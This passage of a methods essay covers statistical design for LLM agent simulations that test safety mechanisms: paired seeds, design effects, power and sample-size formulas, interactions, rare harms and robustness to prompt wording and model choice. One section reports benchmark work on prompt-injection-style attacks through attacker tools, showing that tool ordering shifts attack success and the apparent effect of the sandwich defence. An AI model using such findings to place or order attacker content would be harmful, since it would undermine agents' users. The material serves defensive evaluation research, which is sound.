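An r above 0.9 is unlikely with LLM agents, because their replies differ even when the worlds match. In the invented market, the design effect gives a rough ceiling on r. The variance between runs is 36 squared points, of which about 20 comes from lasting differences between runs and 16 from chance in individual tasks. If the seed fixes all the lasting differences, audits leave them unchanged, and the paired runs share nothing else, then r = 20/36 ≈ 0.56. The variance of a paired difference is then about what it would be if the tasks were independent, so the design effect is close to 1 for the comparison, although it is 2.25 for each arm.

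Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They ran five models on each seed and measured the share of an agent's notes that were false at the end. Here a cluster is the five models that share a topic, not the tasks in a run. Over nine seeds, the correlation within a cluster was 0.69, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.69, or about 3.75. Their 45 runs therefore provided as much information as 12 independent runs. They also gave the agent verified facts either early or late, using the same seeds for both schedules. With 44 seeds, the design effect was 3.56 to 3.66 for the average under one schedule but only 1.14 to 1.47 for the difference between schedules. A difficult topic raised the share of false notes under both schedules, so subtracting one from the other removed most of the topic's influence.

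Applying the design effect for an average to the comparison would have badly overstated its uncertainty. But the comparison's low design effect is specific to that experiment. If audits work only in dishonest populations, for example, their effect varies from seed to seed, so pairing removes less of the variance. These quantities are also hard to estimate from a handful of seeds. The seed accounted for 2.0% of the variance in Chen and colleagues' first three seeds and 68.8% in all nine.

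Pairing helped less in Ezaki and colleagues' study, which used 12 simulator seeds as blocks and ran every condition once in each block. In some of the experiments, the agents received the same prompt in every block, so the seed could not affect their choices. The blocks were still valid units, but they measured only how the models' replies to one prompt vary, not how behavior varies across worlds. The main effect was large enough that the extra precision hardly mattered. Compared with a reminder of similar length, a short description of how the server might recover reduced missed deadlines by 29.2 points in GPT-6-luna and 36.5 points in Claude Haiku 5.5, and the difference had the same sign in all 12 blocks for both models.

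When model outputs are random, the difference within a single pair is weak evidence of what the mechanism did in that pair. Sheng and colleagues tested a program that takes over briefly when a robot stalls. On one task, 63.5% of the attempts that had failed without the program succeeded with it, but 43.2% also succeeded when the robot tried again on the same seed without it. The overall success rate, which also accounts for attempts that succeeded without the program but failed with it, rose by 13.5 percentage points. In the invented market, an experimenter who wants to say that audits "rescued" particular runs needs the same control, a second run of each seed without audits.

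Both arms of a pair should also run at about the same time. Sheng and colleagues repeated the same 324 attempts in eleven rounds with identical code, and the success rate without intervention varied over a range of 14.5 points, compared with the roughly 9 they expected by chance if the attempts were independent. Ezaki and colleagues also found that response rates to identical prompts changed between batches of data. If all the runs without audits come first, such drift looks like an effect of audits. Interleaving the arms in random order prevents this.

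### Analysing a small number of runs

Four methods account for the structure of the data. The simplest reduces each run to one number, such as its harm rate, and applies a t-test to those numbers or, with shared seeds, to the differences within pairs. If all runs have the same length, this loses no relevant information when testing a mechanism that acts on the whole run. The method assumes that run averages are roughly normally distributed. That assumption fails if runs tend towards one of two extremes, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study, where the overall average described only 8.2% of the runs in the main sample. In that case, a report should give the share of runs that end at each extreme.

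A cluster bootstrap draws whole runs at random from the data, with replacement, recalculates the effect and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an interval. Sheng and colleagues drew whole seeds, keeping the three repeats of each seed together. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it cannot produce variation that the sample lacks. If every seed gives the same difference, the interval has zero width, as Ezaki and colleagues point out.

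A mixed model analyses individual tasks and adds a term for the run:

outcome of task i in run j = baseline + effect of audits + u_j + noise

Here u_j is the amount by which run j differs from other runs in its arm. Mixed models are useful when runs have different lengths or when there are several levels, such as tasks within runs within scenarios. But with few runs, the estimated variance of u_j is often far off. If the estimate is zero, the model treats all tasks as independent, which is the error it was meant to prevent.

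A randomization test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. If audits have no effect, each difference between paired runs could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test recalculates the average difference for every combination of signs and finds the share of results at least as extreme as the real one. It does not assume that the differences are normally distributed, but it cannot produce a small p-value from only a few pairs. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and no result can be significant at the 0.05 level.

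The figures below apply to the invented market, with approximately normal run averages.

| Method | Five runs per arm | Twelve runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on paired run averages | Interval of ±2.78 standard errors | Interval of ±2.20 standard errors |
| Cluster bootstrap of pairs | "95%" interval covers the truth about 85% of the time | About 91% of the time |
| Mixed model, unpaired runs | Estimates no variation between runs in about 1 experiment in 10 | About 1 in 100 |
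| Randomization test, paired | Smallest p-value 0.0625 | Smallest p-value 0.0005 |

For most simulation studies of this size, the t-test on run averages is the best main analysis because its confidence interval accounts for the small sample. A randomization test is a good check when there are at least six pairs of runs. It can also reach significance with five unpaired runs per arm, since ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, making the smallest possible p-value 2/252, or 0.008. None of the four methods compensates for having few runs, and trying them all and reporting the most favourable result makes false positives more likely.

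In the factorial experiment with eight cells, the experimenter can use the same 16 seeds in every cell. Each seed then gives one estimate of every main effect and interaction, and the experimenter needs only the average and spread of those 16 estimates to analyze each effect. If every two runs with the same seed have a correlation of 0.56, the standard error of a main effect falls from 1.06 to about 0.70 points.

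### Choosing seeds before seeing results

Seeds act as the sample, so choosing among them after seeing the results amounts to choosing the data. Suppose audits in the invented market do nothing, and the experimenter runs ten pairs with unrelated draws but reports only the five most favourable. The reported reduction in harm would average about 6 points, twice the smallest effect that matters. Trying up to three separate sets of seeds and stopping at the first significant result is less blatant, but it still raises the false positive rate to about 14%.

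Even honestly chosen seeds can mislead if there are only a few and later comparisons keep reusing them. Chen and colleagues measured several interventions against a control with three seeds, in which one of the five models never ended with mostly false notes. With 44 seeds, the same model ended with mostly false notes in at least 68% of runs. Their conclusions about the interventions happened to hold against the larger control, but an intervention tested only on that model with the three-seed control would have appeared to have no harm to prevent.

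The plan should therefore name the seeds, for instance 1001 to 1016, and the report should include the results from all of them. Seeds used to develop the simulation or find a promising effect belong in a separate set. Sheng and colleagues kept their development and test seeds apart, and the average gain over four tasks fell from 6.9 points on the development seeds to 3.9 on the test seeds.

Some runs will fail for technical reasons, so the plan needs a rule for replacing them that doesn't depend on their results. When a connection failed, Ezaki and colleagues reran the whole group under the same seed, made at most two attempts and stored the excluded replies separately. They kept refusals and unreadable answers in the data and treated them as decisions to wait, because the models under study had produced them.

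## Variation from wording, ordering and choice of model

Running a simulation with different seeds samples the chance events within one simulated setting. If every run of the invented market uses the same prompt, mix of agents and language model, a thousand seeds will show the effect of audits in that setting very precisely, but they will not show whether the effect holds under another prompt, in another market or with another model.

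### The floor under the standard error

The operators of the invented market want to compare only two settings, audits on and audits off. Statisticians call audits a fixed factor because these settings, or levels, are of interest in themselves. A scenario (a particular starting situation, with its agents, goods and instructions) is usually only one example of the many situations in which the operators might use audits. Scenario is therefore usually a random factor, meaning one whose levels represent a wider set. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random for this reason, but treats models as fixed because researchers usually pick them deliberately.

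Suppose that the true effect of audits in the invented market varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 4 points. The experimenter samples S scenarios and makes m runs with audits and m without in each. Then

variance of the estimated average effect = σ²(scenario)/S + σ²(run)/(S·m)

Here σ²(scenario) is 4² = 16, and σ²(run) is the variance of the difference between one run with audits and one without, 36 + 36 = 72. Adding seeds increases m, which shrinks only the second term, so the total variance cannot fall below the first term unless scenarios are added. Using the same scenarios in both arms keeps differences in their overall level of harm out of the first term, just as with shared seeds.

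With one scenario and 1,000 runs per arm, the standard error calculated from the runs is 0.27 points, but it is 4.0 points when the result is used to estimate the average over all scenarios. If audits made no difference on average, about nine in ten such experiments would still find a significant effect, because audits can have a real effect in the scenario tested even if they have none on average.

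The table shows what happens in the invented market when the experimenter spreads 64 runs per arm over more scenarios and analyses one difference per scenario.

| Scenarios (S) | Runs per arm in each (m) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4.1 points | Cannot be calculated |
| 4 | 16 | 2.3 points | ±7.2 points |
| 8 | 8 | 1.8 points | ±4.2 points |
| 16 | 4 | 1.5 points | ±3.1 points |
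| 64 | 1 | 1.2 points | ±2.3 points |

The last row gives the most precise average, but with only one run per arm, researchers cannot separate variation between scenarios from variation between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by an LLM, uses three repeats for the same reason.

Each random factor adds its own term to the variance of the estimate, divided by that factor's number of levels, so running fifty scenarios with a single prompt wording barely reduces the error from wording. Messing shows this with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers compared by LLM judges. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five wordings. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra pairs had narrowed the interval around the average verdict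 for that particular judge and wording.

### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a seemingly trivial choice, the format of an agent's persona. Two LLM agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player trying to maximise its long-term payoff, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. Each condition had 30 seeds, and the run was the unit of analysis.

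Changing the paragraph to a bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A team that had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format had almost no effect.

An October follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, compared the paragraph, list and table formats using the same seeds in every condition. Cooperation in GPT-5.2 was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list, a drop of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). Moving from paragraph to table changed it by only 1.2 points, so an experimenter who checked just those two formats would have missed the drop. The three texts do not match word for word. The instruction to stay competitive is a separate item in the list but a trailing clause in the paragraph, so emphasis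 may explain part of the drop. It cannot easily explain all of it, because the table repeats the list's wording almost exactly without a similar drop in cooperation.

A prompt change can affect a group of agents differently from a single agent, so it needs to be tested in the group. Against four scripted opponents, switching the prompt from a paragraph to a table moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average, but the effect almost vanished when two LLM agents played each other. The effect of switching from a paragraph to a list grew from 27 points against the scripted opponents to 75 between the two LLM agents.

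These experiments measured the level of cooperation and did not test a safety mechanism. A change in format could shift harm equally in both arms and leave the effect of audits unchanged. That is unlikely with shifts this large, because cooperation was already near its maximum in the paragraph version. A rule designed to raise cooperation could add at most 2 points there, compared with up to 77 in the list version.

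### Stronger claims need wider checks

Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims need a wider range of checks. Researchers who use a simulation to suggest a hypothesis should show that the result does not depend on one prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs checks on the agents' descriptions, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measurement method. Claims about policies and interventions need the widest checks, since readers may take them as predictions about the real world. Most studies of safety mechanisms make claims of this last kind.

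They also separate conditions that are part of what is being studied from choices about how to implement the simulation. In the invented market, the share of dishonest agents is part of what is being studied, so if audits work only where that share is high, the experimenter has learned where to use them. The format of the persona is an implementation choice, and if the effect depends on it, the finding is about the implementation. The experimenter should decide before seeing results which choices belong in each category and how much change would overturn the claim. Ye and colleagues leave that threshold to the researcher. For the invented market, the smallest effect that matters can serve as the threshold, since a change of format that moves the effect of audits by less than 3 points will often not change the decision.

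A check that finds no significant change is weak evidence of robustness, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge and their own results illustrate. In May they simulated a social network of GPT-5.2 agents and measured how strongly agents associated with others who shared their opinion, on a scale where 0 means random mixing. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised the score by 0.030, while making agents more active had no significant effect. In the October study, the longer feed changed the score by 0.001 and greater activity raised it by 0.068. Both studies used 30 seeds per condition.

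### Details with no bearing on the claim

Bounite and Iklassov studied easily overlooked details of a run that carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defence. Their main example is Python's hash seed, a number that affects the order in which Python lists the members of a set. Python picks a new seed each time a program starts, unless the user fixes it. Agent Security Bench stores the names of an agent's tools in a set, so the hash seed determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

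Runs with the same hash seed on the same server gave identical verdicts on all 400 cases. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B. Its overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points, because some attacks began to succeed as others began to fail. Bounite and Iklassov traced the effect to the tool order by comparing single cases under two seeds. The verdict never differed in the 5,439 comparisons where both seeds produced the same order.

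A five-point shift can distort a comparison. The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, appeared to lower attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points under one hash seed and by 1.8 under another. The paper that introduced Agent Security Bench reports 39 effects of this defence and two others, each as a single figure, and 32 of them are no larger than 5 points. Those figures come from different models, so the comparison suggests only that effects this small may be unreliable.

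Sorting the tool list alphabetically makes the order constant but introduces a bias. All the attacker tools in the benchmark have names that begin with a capital letter, all the harmless ones begin with a lowercase letter, and computers usually sort capitals first. The sorted list therefore puts the attacker's tool at the top, and the reversed list puts it at the bottom. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the reversed one. For four of the seven agents, the success rates differed by 2.5 points or less. Llama-3.1-8B looked 12.6 points more vulnerable than Mistral-Nemo-12B with the sorted list, but the two were 0.4 points apart with the reversed one.

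Fixing the hash seed or the sorting rule lets anyone reproduce the same verdicts, but the experimenter has still tested only one order and does not know whether the result holds for others. Because every rerun gives the same verdicts, people may trust the result more than they should.

To fix this, Bounite and Iklassov shuffle the tools separately for each case, using a recorded random key, and average the results over several keys. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.1% over twelve keys, between the two extremes. They then retested the sandwich defence, using the same eight new keys with and without it. The defence lowered attack success under every key, by 4.8 percentage points on average (p = 0.016 after correction for two tests). It had a real effect on this agent, but single runs could not separate that effect from the effect of the hash seed.

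Averaging over orders works for a claim about tools in no particular position. If a real attacker could choose where its tool appears, the relevant figure would be the 48.2% for the worst position.

### Choosing models

One model's behavior is a poor guide to how other models behave, even those from the same developer. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten models play five games against one another, with 300 seeds per match-up. In one of them, the Chicken Game, each player either dares or backs down, and the worst outcome follows if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did. Rankings also changed with the game. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the ten in a game of competing producers and second lowest in Chicken.

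The effect of a safety measure can even change direction between models. In Bounite and Iklassov's experiments, putting markers around the user's task lowered attack success by about 8 points on Qwen3.5-9B but raised it by 18 to 20 points on Qwen3-8B, so the average of the two effects doesn't describe either model.

Researchers could treat models as a random factor and estimate how much the effect varies across all models, but this takes more models than most studies can run. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tried it with six and called the variance estimates indicative rather than precise. That caution is justified because, even without any other noise, a standard deviation estimated from six models has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The models that researchers happen to use are also not a random sample of any population. For most simulation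 studies it is better to treat models as fixed, report the effect for each, and name them in the claim.

### A procedure for the invented market

1. List the choices that the claim does not mention, such as the wording and format of prompts, the order of tools and messages, the agents' names and who moves first. The list should include the rule for unreadable replies. Ye and colleagues counted such replies as defection after one retry, so a format that produced more of them would have lowered cooperation by itself.
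2. Randomise whatever the program can shuffle. Each run draws its own order of tools and turns, and the matching run in the other arm uses the same draw.
3. Cross the few choices that could plausibly change the effect of audits with audits themselves, so that the analysis can estimate the interaction. A small pilot helps to find them.
4. Spread the runs over several scenarios and at least two models.
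5. Limit the claim to what varied.

With 128 runs, the experimenter could write 16 scenarios, each with its own wording, rotate the persona formats across them, and run each scenario twice for every combination of audits (on or off) and model (two of them). If the effect of audits still varies between scenarios by 4 points, now including the influence of wording, its average over the two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference in this effect between the models has a standard error of at least 2.1 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. If a scenario gives an unusual result, the experimenter also can't tell whether its content or its wording is responsible without a further experiment that uses several wordings of one scenario.

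The alternative wordings must still set the same task. One of Messing's five prompts for a multiple-choice test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the program cut off many replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it had changed the task as well as the wording.

### Cost and endless checks

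Ye and colleagues discuss the objection that such checks are too expensive, especially for small laboratories. They answer that modest claims need few checks, that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect the claim, and that listing untested choices lets later studies fill the gaps. Testing more scenarios and wordings also need not require more runs, because researchers can spread a fixed number of runs over them. The only addition is the labour of writing and checking the material. Additional models do cost more if each needs its own precise estimate.

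The returns also fall off quickly. Messing projected the precision of 360 possible designs for a safety benchmark scored by LLM judges. Going from one wording and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the starting design and cut the error by only a further 5%. Most of the avoidable error came from the judges and less than 0.5% from the main effect of wording, which only a pilot could have shown. Once a pilot shows that a factor contributes little, the experimenter can stop adding levels of it.

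The objection is stronger against a demand for complete robustness, because no study can rule out that an untried wording would reverse the result. But an experimenter who claims only that audits reduced harm on average across 16 described scenarios, with two named models, does not have to rule that out. Someone who wants to use audits with a third model then knows to repeat the experiment with that model.

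## How many runs to make

The 128 runs in the earlier factorial examples come from a calculation with four inputs. In the invented market, the smallest effect that matters (δ) is 3 points, the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 6 points, the significance threshold is 0.05 and the desired power is 80%.

With n runs per arm, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The result is significant if the estimate lies more than z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would give only 50% power, because half of all estimates would fall short of it. For 80% of estimates to pass the threshold, the true effect has to be another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors larger:

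δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ² = 2 × 2.80² × 6²/3² ≈ 63

Halving the effect or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs needed. The 80% power target is a convention. Combined with a 5% significance threshold, it makes the accepted risk of a false negative four times that of a false positive, as noted in guidelines from Wharton (2021). An experimenter who thinks discarding a working safeguard is as bad as adopting a useless one might prefer 90% power, which takes 85 runs per arm.

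A two-arm experiment with 63 runs per arm takes 126 runs, so testing audits, suspension and the reputation record in three separate experiments would take 378. A factorial design uses every run to estimate all three main effects, so eight cells of 16 runs, or 128 in total, are enough.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* applies the same formula to coding agents. With the median standard deviation in its data, 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. With the largest standard deviation in its data, 1.8 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 51. The formula assumes the standard deviation is known, and estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per agent. This matters most when the formula calls for few runs. The paper's table lists one run per agent as enough to detect a 10-point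 difference, but a single run gives no measure of scatter, so that figure holds only if earlier experiments have established the standard deviation.

### What a small budget can detect

When the budget fixes the number of runs, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. The table shows this effect for the invented market, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate of σ. The last column shows the average size of the statistically significant estimates when the true effect of audits is to prevent 3 harmful tasks per 100.

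| Runs per arm | Minimum detectable effect | Power for a 3-point effect | Average significant estimate of a 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 points | 11% | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 8.0 points | 19% | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 5.5 points | 34% | 5.0 points |
| 40 | 3.8 points | 60% | 3.9 points |
| 64 | 3.0 points | 80% | 3.4 points |

With five seeds per arm, the usual number in this literature, a study can reliably detect only effects of about two standard deviations or larger. In the invented market, two standard deviations is 12 percentage points, so audits would have to cut harm from 20% to 8% for the study to reliably detect their effect.

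*AgentCity*, published in April 2026 before its main experiment had results, at least states in advance the smallest difference it can detect, which is 1.5 standard deviations with ten seeds per cell. The figure is this high partly because it includes a correction for testing six comparisons. Without the correction, comparing ten runs with ten others could detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The paper budgets $400 for 40 runs with 200 agents each. At that price, 63 runs in each of its four configurations would cost about $2,500, a modest sum for a study this detailed, and could detect a difference of half a standard deviation before correction.

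### Why weak studies exaggerate

With five runs per arm, an estimate usually has to be around 9 points to be significant. If audits really prevent 3 harmful tasks per 100, most experiments miss the effect, and the significant estimates are about three times its true size. About one in 30 significant results has the wrong sign, making audits appear to increase harm. Even without any cheating, if researchers publish only the significant results, readers will conclude that audits work very well.

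Exaggerated estimates also lead later studies to use too few runs. An experimenter who plans around the published estimate of 9 points will calculate that seven or eight runs per arm are enough, and will probably fail to detect the smaller true effect.

For the same reason, calculating power after an experiment from the observed effect adds nothing to the p-value. This "observed power" is just the p-value in another form. A result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values give lower power. In the ten-run experiment on audits that found a 4-point reduction (p = 0.32), observed power is about 15%. Every non-significant result therefore looks underpowered by this measure, even one from a study with thousands of runs.

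A minimum detectable effect calculated after the experiment is more useful, because it depends on the scatter and the number of runs but not on the observed effect. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) reports one for an experiment on language model design. Basavaraj and Kumar trained three versions of a small model with eight seeds each. One version was unchanged, one removed a particular component from the output of the attention mechanism, and one removed an arbitrary component as a control. The control's prediction error differed from the unchanged model's by 0.0011, which was not significant. The minimum detectable effect was 0.0022, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference as large as the observed one, and the paper therefore reports "no detectable change". Its formula, 2.9 standard deviations of the paired differences divided by √n,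 gives a slightly low figure for eight pairs, where the multiplier should be about 3.3. The confidence interval, from −0.0003 to +0.0024, is still a better guide to which effects remain possible.

### What interactions cost

The estimate of an interaction combines the noise of four groups of runs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, gives the variance as the sum of the four groups' variances, each divided by the number of runs in that group. If N runs are split equally, this is

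4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N,

compared with 4σ²/N for a main effect. The total number of runs is therefore

N = 16(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ².

In the invented market, detecting an interaction of 3 points takes about 500 runs, and one of 1.5 points about 2,000. Unequal groups require more runs for the same precision because the smallest group contributes most of the variance. Dividing 128 runs into four groups of 32 gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while dividing them into one group of 8 and three of 40 gives 2.7.

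In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why interactions need much larger samples than main effects. The estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect, so it needs four times the sample to reach the same precision. Gelman also assumes the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which quadruples the required sample again. Under these assumptions, a study with 80% power for the main effect has only about 11% power for the interaction.

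Both steps depend on definitions. The doubled standard error assumes balanced data and simple averages, as a follow-up with the same title (2023) explains. It also assumes that the interaction is the full difference in differences. Textbooks that use half of that difference get the same standard error for interactions and main effects, and some conclude that a factorial has equal power for both. But halving both the interaction and its standard error doesn't change the number of runs needed. Power is equal only if the halved interaction is as large as the main effect. *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects* argues that this is unlikely in nature, because treatments with such an interaction would have no effect on their own.

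Interactions this large may be less unlikely among safety mechanisms. Two safeguards that catch the same agents also have an interaction of this size, but with the opposite sign. In the overlapping market, the interaction is 8 points and each main effect is 4, so the interaction and the main effects each take about 71 runs to detect. Assuming that interactions are half as large as main effects is a reasonable default for largely unrelated treatments, but it overstates the number of runs needed for safeguards designed to back each other up.

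*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* recommends planning from the shape of the interaction, which is easier. Suppose audits in the invented market prevent 3 harmful tasks per 100 when suspension is off.

| Effect of audits once suspension is on | Interaction | Total runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed: 3 more harmful tasks | 6 points | 126 |
| Gone | 3 points | 502 |
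| Reduced by 70%, to 0.9 fewer | 2.1 points | 1,025 |
| Halved, to 1.5 fewer | 1.5 points | 2,009 |

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the equivalent figures for psychology. If a two-group study needs 100 people, a four-group study of a condition that removes 70% of that effect needs 800 people.

Interactions of three mechanisms require even more runs. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, quotes the statistician Byar, who put the variances of two-way and three-way interactions at 4 and 16 times that of a main effect. Detecting a three-way interaction of 3 points would therefore take 2,000 runs. The review also recounts Neyman's objection that a factorial is "rather a poor experiment" because it has little power to show what each treatment does alone, and Yates's reply that Neyman's example exaggerated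 the interaction.

An experimenter with 128 runs should not promise to find interactions, but an interaction estimate is worth reporting with its 95% interval, which will be about ±4 points. An operator who already uses suspension and only wants to know whether to add audits doesn't need to estimate the interaction. A two-arm experiment with suspension on in both arms answers that question with 126 runs.

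### Rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a simulation may produce none. If each of n independent trials ends in harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the upper 95% limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand independent tasks without a disaster therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. If the tasks come from ten runs of the invented market and the design effect is the same 2.25 as for ordinary harm, they count as about 444 independent tasks, and the upper limit rises to about 7 in 1,000. If a disaster tends to spread through a whole market once it starts, the ten runs amount to only ten trials, and up to 26% of runs could contain a disaster.

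The rule is also a poor basis for planning if the experimenter assumes that no incidents will occur. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without an incident. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half that limit, 3,000 trials will still produce at least one incident 78% of the time.

To compare two rare rates, the experimenter replaces σ² with the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome in each arm:

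n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives about 2,300 independent trials per arm, with 46 harms expected without the mechanism and 23 with it. In the invented market, that means 23 runs per arm if tasks are independent, or about 52 with a design effect of 2.25. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% requires about 23,500 trials per arm, because harms are ten times rarer.

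### What a pilot can tell

The standard deviation usually comes from a pilot, and a small pilot estimates it imprecisely. With five runs, the 95% interval for the true value extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If a five-run pilot of the invented market gives a standard deviation of 6 points, the main experiment might need anywhere from 23 to about 520 runs per arm. A twenty-run pilot with the same result narrows that range to between 36 and 134.

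A pilot of five runs also underestimates the standard deviation 59% of the time, so studies planned from such pilots tend to be too small. Multiplying the estimate by about 1.6 makes it at least as large as the true value in 80% of cases, but raises the 63 runs per arm to more than 150. An alternative that takes fewer runs is to start with a provisional number and recalculate it partway through, using only the scatter within cells. Because the recalculation ignores the differences between cells, it hardly affects the rate of false positives.

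The effect size used to choose the number of runs should not come from a pilot. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, describe a medical pilot with 100 patients per group, in which 94% survive with the treatment and 90% without it. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from −4 to 12. If the true effect is 1 point, a study sized to detect 4 points has one sixteenth of the sample it needs. *AgentCity* describes its own pilots, with five runs per cell, as exploratory, but it still understates the uncertainty. It gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 2.1 for an observed effect of 0.8 standard deviations, but the lower end for two groups of five is closer to −0.5.

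The experimenter can set the smallest effect that matters without a pilot, because it comes from the decision the study informs. A realistic guess at the true effect still helps the experimenter judge what the study is likely to find. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from the effect when everything works as intended, halving it to allow for variation, and then multiplying by the share of cases in which the treatment acts at all. Suppose audits in the invented market prevent 8 harmful tasks per 100 at their best and make no difference in half of all markets. The guess is then 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 points, below the 3 that would justify the cost. The experimenter will therefore probably have to argue that audits are not worth buying, which means ruling out a 3-point effect. If the true effect is 2 points, the study has to resolve a gap of 1 point. By the formula for two arms, this takes about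 565 runs per arm, nine times as many as detecting a 3-point effect.

### Simulating the analysis

The formulas assume equal scatter in every cell and roughly normal run averages. When these assumptions are doubtful, the experimenter can find the power by simulation, as MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions* describes: generate artificial data many times, fit the planned model to each set and count the significant results. For the invented market, a short program would

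1. draw 16 harm rates for each of the eight cells, from distributions with the assumed means and scatter;
2. run the planned regression on these 128 numbers and record whether the effect of audits is significant;
3. repeat this 2,000 times and report the share of significant results.

The program runs in seconds because it doesn't use a language model. With 2,000 repetitions, the estimated power is accurate to about 2 percentage points. The program can include any feature of the real study, such as runs that tend toward one of two extremes, failed runs, or a stricter threshold to account for several tests. Setting the effect of audits to zero in the same program gives the false positive rate, which should be close to 5%. If it is far higher, something is wrong with the planned analysis, which is better to learn before paying for the runs.

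### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

If the claim covers many scenarios, the experimenter also has to choose how many runs to make in each. Mammadli and colleagues ran into this when they compared language models in games against a fixed set of opponents, which play the part of scenarios. Their formula for the minimum detectable effect is

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/M],

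where M is the number of opponents that both models faced (eight), K is the number of seeds per opponent, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' variances between seeds, and ω² is the variance of the gap between the models from one opponent to another. More seeds shrink only the terms divided by K. The share of model pairs that they could tell apart stopped growing at about 150 seeds, and in some games the comparisons remained inconclusive even with 300. Further progress would have required more opponents.

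When new scenarios are available at a price, the best number of runs per arm in each scenario is

m = √[(σ²(run)/σ²(scenario)) × (cost of a scenario/cost of a pair of runs)].

In the invented market, the variance of a difference between two runs is 72 and the variance of the effect between scenarios is 16. Suppose a scenario costs $100 to write and check, and a pair of runs, one with audits and one without, costs $10. The best number of pairs per scenario is then m = √(4.5 × 10) ≈ 7. With 7 pairs per scenario, detecting an average effect of 3 points takes about 23 scenarios and $3,900. With one pair it would take 77 scenarios and $8,500, and with 20 pairs it would take 18 scenarios and $5,400. The total cost changes little near the optimum, so rough guesses at the variances are good enough.

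### Stopping early

Checking results as runs finish and stopping once p falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. With five equally spaced checks, a mechanism with no effect reaches significance in about 14% of experiments.

Group sequential designs allow the experimenter to check results partway through by using stricter thresholds, fixed in advance. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule with one check halfway, the experimenter stops there only if p is below 0.005 and otherwise tests at 0.048 at the end. The overall false positive rate stays at 5%, and the loss of power is negligible. In the invented market, the first check would come after 64 of the 128 runs, eight per cell. If audits prevent 6 harmful tasks per 100, the experiment stops there about 89% of the time, saving half the runs. If they prevent 3, it stops early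 about 21% of the time, and the estimates from those experiments average 5 per 100 rather than 3. Researchers who stop early for success should therefore report this next to their estimate.

The plan can also allow stopping when success has become unlikely. This does not create false positives, but it leaves a wide interval, so the experimenter cannot report that the mechanism has no effect.

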